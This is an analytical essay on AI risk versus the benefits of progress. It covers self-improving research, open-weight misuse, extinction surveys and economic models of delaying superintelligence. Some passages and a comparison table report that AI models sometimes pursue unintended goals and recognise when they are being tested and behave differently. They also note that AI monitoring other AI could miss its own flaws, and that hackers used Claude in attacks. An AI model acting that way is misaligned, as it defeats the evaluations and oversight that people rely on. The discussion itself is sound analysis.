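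Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, if AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster. If AI does 99 percent of it, research goes about 50 times faster. Anthropic thinks the human share is already small, because most progress comes from running many experiments and fixing what breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor's group expects other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or real-world data.

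Research may also get harder as AI improves. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 50 percent faster. The next would take 8 months and the one after that a little over 5. If this continued, every later generation would arrive within 36 months of the start. But if each generation also requires 50 percent more research than the last, each will still take 12 months.

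Computing has sped up its own development for decades, because engineers use computers to design better chips. Yet Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved quickly, but not explosively. Chip companies had to hire and train those researchers, however, while an AI company that automates research could add more AI researchers by buying computing power.

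Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is contributing to its own development. The measurements are less clear. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of an index of AI capability. Epoch, which created the index, estimates 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17 percent faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's own index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending.

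Those last two findings come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI is close to taking over research. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmarks suggest that agents can handle much longer tasks, but these measurements are imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

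AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to become self-sustaining. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### A substitute for thinking

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, because most industries can use them and they lead to further inventions. AI also fits that description. This is hardly a reason to restrain it, since electricity did so much good by being useful almost everywhere.

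The argument for an exception is that AI could replace thinking. Electric motors replaced muscle, and people moved to work that needed more skill or judgment. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. When machines took over the arithmetic, people still had to decide what to calculate. If AI becomes better than people at deciding too, they may have much less work to move to.

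AI has made some progress towards this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it to start a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. The same model controls a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

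Mollick's definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 the best agent matched a professional's work on 16.1 percent of the projects, up from 2.5 percent eight months earlier. The improvement is rapid, but a paying client would still have rejected the agent's work on about five out of six projects.

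The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. So far, AI's effect on jobs looks more like the disruption earlier technologies caused than like the end of human work.

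AI's generality creates a more unusual problem for safety. When early electrical wiring caused fires, people worked out how to prevent them without relying on the wiring for help. AI companies now use AI to monitor other models, search their records and run safety research. A flaw in a model's judgment could therefore make it worse at finding flaws, including its own. Human reviewers can check a sample of the work, but the share they check will shrink as the amount grows.

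### Copying and misuse

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Some developers publish that file, and their models are called open-weight. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to answer requests that the developer taught it to refuse.

Earlier software has had the same problem. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The next month, criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

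AI can find such weaknesses as well as exploit them. Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that fixing the flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases.

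The defenders' head start is short. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and the leading closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. If the estimate is about right, restricting access to a dangerous model gives defenders roughly half a year, which is enough for many urgent repairs but probably not for replacing old hospital computers.

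Copying a model costs almost nothing, but using it on a large scale is expensive. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A criminal who wanted to run thousands of agents for weeks would need a lot of money or stolen computing power. The expense will be less of a barrier if prices keep falling, and it does little to stop someone who needs only a few good answers.

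The main concern in biology is that AI could supply skill, because an attacker may lack skill rather than labour. In 2025 Götting and colleagues gave virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The virologists answered about 22 percent correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI or only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the steps.

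The trial is better evidence of what a beginner could do in 2025, and it suggests that hands-on skill is still an obstacle. It is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, or about trained biologists who need help with one difficult step. AI could increase the danger without inventing anything new, by enabling more people to make a known weapon.

### When the builders give the warning

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Few industries have warned about their own product this way, and makers of leaded petrol and asbestos spent decades denying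 the danger.

Scientists have warned about their own work before. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists on the bomb project petitioned President Truman, warning that atomic bombs could open an era of devastation. They were right about the weapons' power. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most of the work resumed under safety rules the following year, and the outbreaks they had feared never came. Scientists' warnings about their own work can turn out to be false alarms, although the biologists' precautions may have helped prevent outbreaks.

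In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people lost control of AI, the median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the inconsistency suggests that many researchers were giving a rough impression rather than a careful estimate.

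Forecasters in the 2022 tournament that Clancy used for engineered pandemics also estimated the risk from AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction less, although they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right that people would survive it.

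Both surveys predate the autonomous agents of 2026, but they show that concern extends well beyond a few executives. Even the superforecasters' figure is high for something that could kill everyone, because a 0.38 percent chance of eight billion deaths equals about 30 million expected deaths.

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of disaster to make their products seem powerful, or to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for the option of a pause in June 2026. Scientific American added that the company was already a front-runner, and a pause might preserve its lead.

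Thomas Edison gave a warning of this kind in the 1880s. His company sold direct current, and he campaigned against his rivals' alternating current, calling it deadly to the public. He had an obvious commercial motive, but he was partly right, since high-voltage wires did kill people. Cities adopted alternating current anyway, because it could carry power much farther and engineers learned to make it safer.

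The companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but this promise requires no action until they agree. Its commitment to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's is more meaningful because it does not depend on anyone else. The detailed accounts of models attacking outsiders are also hard to explain as advertising. But the companies are still building more capable models, so their warnings should count for less than the evidence they publish and the judgment of researchers with no commercial interest in AI.

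### How AI compares with earlier technologies

| Feature | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear power | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals its makers did not intend | Sometimes | No | No, but can evolve | No | No |
| Can recognise a test and behave differently | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Makers cannot fully explain how it works | Yes | No | Partly | No | Only at first |
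| One failure could do permanent harm worldwide | Disputed | Possibly, in a large war | Possibly | No | No |
| Speeds up its own development | Yes, by a disputed amount | No | No | No | A little |
| Useful in most kinds of work | Most mental work | No | No | Only as a source of electricity | Yes |
| Cheap to copy | Yes, once the file is public | No | Yes, it copies itself | No | No |
| Makers warn of disaster | Many | Many | Some | Few | Edison, about his rivals |

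AI shares several of these features with technologies that people accepted, so none of those features would justify an exception on its own. Electricity is at least as widely useful, and Edison opened his first central power station 15 years before physicists discovered the electron. Ordinary software is just as easy to copy, and computers have long helped engineers design better computers.

No earlier technology has combined speed, reach and spread with unintended goals and an ability to recognise when it is being tested. Each of these features can make the others more dangerous. Faster development leaves less time to find out what a model's goals are, and if someone discovers a dangerous goal after the model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

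Counting the "yes" entries in a column does not settle whether a technology is an exception. The most important entry for AI is "disputed", in the row on permanent worldwide harm. If an AI failure could not cause such harm, the other features would justify careful regulation but not dropping the presumption for progress. If it could, AI's dangers would resemble those of an engineered pathogen, though its benefits would resemble those of electricity.

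## Lives lost by waiting against the risk of catastrophe

If frontier AI could either kill everyone or cure most diseases, people may die because it came too soon or too late. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk the cures would justify. Their answers range from almost none to 97 percent, mainly because they disagree about how to value longer lives and greater wealth and about whose lives to count.

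### Now or never

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes.

His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

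(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

The limit is this high mostly because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, although people have other options.

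### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk falls at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is e^(−*kt*) times what it was at the start. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀).

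With *k* = 0.1, this risk is about 19 percent. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and each would have had an 81 percent chance of a very long life, so the delay would lose about 2 percent of the possible long lives. The gain and loss are almost equal, and with further waiting the loss is larger.

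The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent. The figures are only illustrative because nobody knows the real starting risk or how quickly research would lower it.

| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 50% | 700 years |
| 0.05 | 8.7 years | 32% | 770 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% | 900 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 5% | 1,190 years |
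| 1 | 3.0 years | 2% | 1,270 years |

The best delay is longest when research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a moderate rate. If research barely lowers the risk, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if it lowers the risk quickly, a short delay is enough to get most of the safety benefit.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and people wait until the risk is down to 1 percent. That takes 39 years, and at the assumed death rate about 62 percent of the people alive today would die before the launch. The average life expectancy of everyone alive today would be about 550 years, compared with 700 if they launched at once with a 50 percent chance of extinction.

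### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst-off

People may care less about distant years. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, the later centuries of a very long life are worth little to them, while dying soon is nearly as bad as it would be without discounting. They should therefore wait longer before launching. But if life after the launch would also be much better, impatient people want that better life sooner, and this can outweigh the first effect.

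Most people are also averse to risk. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a small payment added. Bostrom takes his measure of this aversion from health economics research. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, using his formulas with *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
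|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 11.6 years | 16% |
| Discounting, and life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | 26% |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | 8.5 years | 21% |

Even if the later life were a million times as good, people should still wait about 3.4 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the basic model, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to launch within a month. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and that the old and ill are also less able to wait. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch earlier.

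That conclusion would weaken if years beyond about 70 added little to a person's life, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this premise, which he thinks seems plausible only because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

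### Why pause late

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. But Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their research, instead of guessing from weaker ones. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

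The formula shows why this favours a short pause at that stage. If *k* were 2 during the first months, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 1.2 percent. Once *k* had dropped to 0.05, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 32 percent. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can even make sense to speed up the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner.

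Developers would learn from tests during the pause, so they should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This works only if the tests are informative, but current models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom estimates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although for a 30-year-old its likelihood may matter as much as the rate of safety progress.

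### What the calculation leaves out

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. The omission is more striking given the comparison with surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent.

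Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom can too easily deflect criticism. Readers will come away believing that superintelligence should arrive soon, but if anyone attacks that conclusion, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. When other readers made similar complaints, Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sensible position and is therefore worth studying separately. This is a good defence of the research, and Bostrom warns in the paper that the models do not support any particular policy, but it is less convincing as a defence of the abstract, where he describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

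Critics also object that people care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom does consider love for relatives: a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This doesn't account for the wish that humanity continue after everyone alive today has died. Bostrom replied to critics that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out, and this seems right.

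Even modest concern for the future greatly changes the result. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy (*k* = 0.1) to make humanity's survival more likely. If the starting risk is 50 percent, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would be 7 percent instead of 19 percent.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could represent the share of humanity that dies rather than the chance that everyone dies. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance of extinction is then equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, but the chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild after the killing.

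Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance, and that killing people by lottery would have very unequal results even if everyone faced the same chance. These differences are real, but they don't fully answer the objection, because launching a system that has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is also a deliberate choice, and the later models still treat that chance as equivalent to the certain death of 19 percent of people.

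All the models also assume that a successful launch gives long life to everyone and the worst failure is death. The case for an early launch would be weaker if only the rich received the treatments, or if AI helped a dictator create Toby Ord's "world in chains".

### What greater wealth is worth

Bostrom's results depend mostly on longer lives, but accelerationists also promise enormous wealth. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examines how much risk that could justify. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People should keep using it until

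value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Six is less than 10, so at first the growth is worth the risk. As people become richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and eventually the ratio passes 10 and the growth is no longer worth the risk.

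How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 2 percent, they should not use it at all for either value of γ.

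When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life today is 6, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more realistic, partly because a γ of 1 implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

His second model has a single risk of extinction, when people first adopt the AI. It also allows for AI possibly halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

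| What AI provides | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At the more realistic values of γ, even unlimited wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few percent. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Anyone who wants to take a large risk with AI therefore needs good reasons to expect medical progress as well as growth, and needs to show that people could not get the same medicine more safely by another route. Like Bostrom's simplest model, this one includes only the options of developing AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk.

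### How much to spend on safety

A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person, which is about $85,000.

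The best amount to spend is smaller, because money cannot remove all of the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade, and safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

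Jones made up several of these numbers, so he also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent of output in 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of all simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that he doesn't know the exact figure but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

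The same economist can consistently accept a 25 percent risk in one paper and favor spending a fortune to reduce a 1 percent risk in another, just as a patient can reasonably agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon. The spending result is less certain than it looks, because nobody has measured how much the money would reduce the risk. If there are too few good researchers or useful experiments to fund, most of an enormous budget would be wasted.

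Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that when wellbeing has a ceiling, society should pay large sums to reduce the risk from AI, and may be better off forgoing AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving overwhelming weight to the distant future. They think democracies could not adopt that standard because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

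### Counting everyone who might live

Someone who does give the distant future that weight would balance speed and safety very differently. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, which has about ten trillion stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

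Despite the lives lost by waiting, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

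In the same article, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because people alive today will benefit only if they survive until the new technology arrives. He had therefore outlined the main argument of his 2026 paper 23 years earlier, although the paper's focus surprised Haggstrom.

The two views lead to very different launch dates on the same facts. Suppose superintelligence would end every other threat to humanity's survival, and those threats now carry a combined 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. Someone who wants humanity to have the best chance of a long future should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to

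0.001 / (*k* + 0.001).

The table again starts from a risk of 50 percent.

| *k* | Counting only people alive today | Counting everyone who might live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch at once, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
| 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, until it is 19% | Wait 39 years, until it is 1% |
| 0.5 | Wait 4.8 years, until it is 5% | Wait 11 years, until it is 0.2% |

When safety research is slow, launching immediately is best if only people alive today count, but if future generations count too, it is best to wait until everyone alive today is dead. With *k* at 0.1, the launch date that is best for humanity's long future is worse for people alive today than an immediate launch with a 50 percent chance of extinction.

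Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gave more weight to the future, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe fell towards zero if AI brought only wealth, but rose above 90 percent if AI also halved the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on his model's assumption that people must adopt the AI now or never. If they can adopt it a few decades later, nearly all of those future generations still get the longer lives, and Bostrom's argument for waiting applies again.

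### Whether faster progress lasts

Accelerationists might say that progress also benefits future generations, because each would inherit a more advanced world. Toby Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, replies that this depends on how humanity ends. He measures the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how well life is going at each moment, an approach he develops in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*.

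Suppose life is worth 1 this year, 2 next year and so on up to 100, after which humanity dies out. A burst of progress now puts everything a year ahead, so life is worth 2 this year. If an asteroid will wipe humanity out in a hundred years whatever people do, the years are worth 2 to 101 and the total rises by 100. But if humanity will destroy itself when its technology reaches a certain level, the end also comes a year earlier, so the years are worth 2 to 100 and the total falls by 1.

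Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so Ord thinks the general argument for faster progress is much weaker than it seems. Like advocates of differential technological development, he would prefer to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. His argument does not apply to a technology that would make humanity safer by arriving sooner, as some people hope superintelligence would.

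In a passage reproduced in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, he adds that if faster progress is bad in the long run, the remaining case for it rests on impatience and amounts to taking from the future to benefit the present. That is a good criticism of someone who simply wants to be richer sooner, but it seems unfair to a person with a fatal disease, who will die if the cure comes late.

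### If AI carried on without people

Some accelerationists think *Astronomical Waste* does not apply to AI. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless. On this view, human extinction would be a terrible loss for the eight billion people alive today, but the rest of the future would not be lost. The sensible comparison would then be between the existing people AI might kill and those it might save.

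The argument depends on what an AI civilisation would be worth. Its members might have no experiences, in which case nothing they did would matter to them. Accelerationists reply that there is no reason why only biological brains should be conscious. But even a conscious civilisation could spend its billions of years on something nobody has reason to value, such as making paperclips.

Suppose an AI civilisation would, on average, be worth 90 percent as much as a human one. Human extinction would then destroy a tenth of the future's value, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one million years instead of ten million. Safety would still matter far more than speed. Speed would matter more only if an AI civilisation were worth almost exactly as much as a human one, or more, and nobody has evidence for such a precise estimate.

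The same accelerationists argue more convincingly that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. People do not normally decide on housing or war by guessing at such distant consequences. A delay to AI might also make no lasting difference if AI systems will eventually take over. The distant effects of extinction are easier to predict than most, because extinction is permanent. But a delay helps future generations only if it permanently lowers the risk rather than postponing extinction.

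## Does going slower lower the total risk?

A delay lowers the risk permanently only if the world becomes safer while people wait. Otherwise, waiting may change nothing or make a catastrophe more likely, depending on where the danger comes from.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, until governments dismantle their nuclear missiles, a false alarm in any year could lead someone to launch them. Step risk comes from each advance to a new level. If the first atomic test in 1945 had any chance of igniting the atmosphere, that chance came all at once, and waiting until 1955 would not have changed it if scientists had learned nothing more by then.

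Pausing a technology delays the risk of taking its next step (step risk), but the risk of staying in the current state (state risk) continues. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* therefore describes the choice of whether to pause as a tradeoff between these two risks.

### Danger multiplied by time

Aschenbrenner and Trammell begin their 2024 draft with state risk alone. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and the cumulative hazard is the sum, over all levels, of

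hazard per year × years spent at that level.

A hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years gives a 39 percent probability of catastrophe, as in the earlier table. If a society moves twice as fast and gets through the same development in 25 years, the cumulative hazard halves and the probability falls to 22 percent. Faster progress also brings dangerous technologies sooner, so the yearly risk may rise even though the total risk falls.

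Going faster lowers the total risk only if the danger eventually fades. If every later level of technology is also dangerous, catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed. If the danger would fade with further progress, stopping for good is the worst policy, because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably go wrong.

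"In the end" could mean thousands of years, though. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (posted as leopold, 2019), Trammell supposed that the current hazard was 1 percent per century. He guessed that most of it came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so halting growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. A reader had cited Toby Ord's estimate of about 19 percent for the risk from human activity over the next hundred years, most of it from technologies that people have yet to develop. If growth halted and the hazard stayed at 0.8 percent per century, the total risk would take about 2,600 years to reach 19 percent.

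On these figures, a temporary halt would be worthwhile even if it achieved very little. Fifty years at the lower rate would add about 0.4 percent of risk. If the risk ahead is 19 percent, the halt lowers the total as long as people use those years to reduce that later risk by more than about 2 percent in relative terms. The simple model leaves out this possibility because its hazard depends only on the level of technology, not on what people learn while they wait.

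### Becoming rich enough to be careful

Aschenbrenner and Trammell use rising wealth to explain why advanced technology would eventually become safe. In their fuller model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. Poor societies accept the danger because they badly need the extra consumption. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they give up a larger share of their potential consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and then falls, as pollution has done in some countries.

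This works only if γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At 1 or below, even the best policy eventually leads to catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell, like Jones, favour values above 1, and they use 1.5 in their main illustration. They set the current risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent a year and choose the other numbers so that it begins to fall about 25 years from now. Under these assumptions, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

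The wealth argument supports strict regulation, because growth brings safety only by making people willing to pay for it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say their results do not support Andreessen's hostility to heavy regulation of AI.

It may also work too slowly to help with AI. If the most dangerous period comes within ten years, a hazard that starts to fall in 25 years will do so too late, unless AI itself makes people much richer first.

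### When speed does not help

Step risk, the risk that comes with each step in developing a technology, does not depend on how fast people take the steps. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe carry a total risk of almost 10 percent, whether scientists run them over one year or ten. Scientists can lower the total only by cancelling some of the experiments or making them safer.

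Hurrying can also make each step more dangerous. Suppose the step hazard per year rises with speed raised to the power ζ. The step risk from a given amount of progress is then proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, speed does not affect the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles it. Some precautions become cheaper per experiment when many experiments run at once. For instance, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against accidents at every laboratory. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, do not become cheaper because each laboratory needs its own.

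Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Let *v* be the speed of progress relative to today's, and let ζ be 2. The cumulative hazard over a stretch of development is then

*a*/*v* + *b* × *v*,

where *a* is the state risk and *b* the step risk at today's speed. It is lowest when *v* is the square root of *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, the safest speed is about 2.2 times today's. If the two numbers are the other way round, it is about 0.45 times today's.

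In the December 2025 version of their paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business writer Web Smith goes much further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), arguing that people must outrun danger and should show caution by steering rather than braking. But 0.45 is also a positive speed, so when there is some state risk, the result is a reason not to stop forever, but it doesn't settle whether people are now going too fast.

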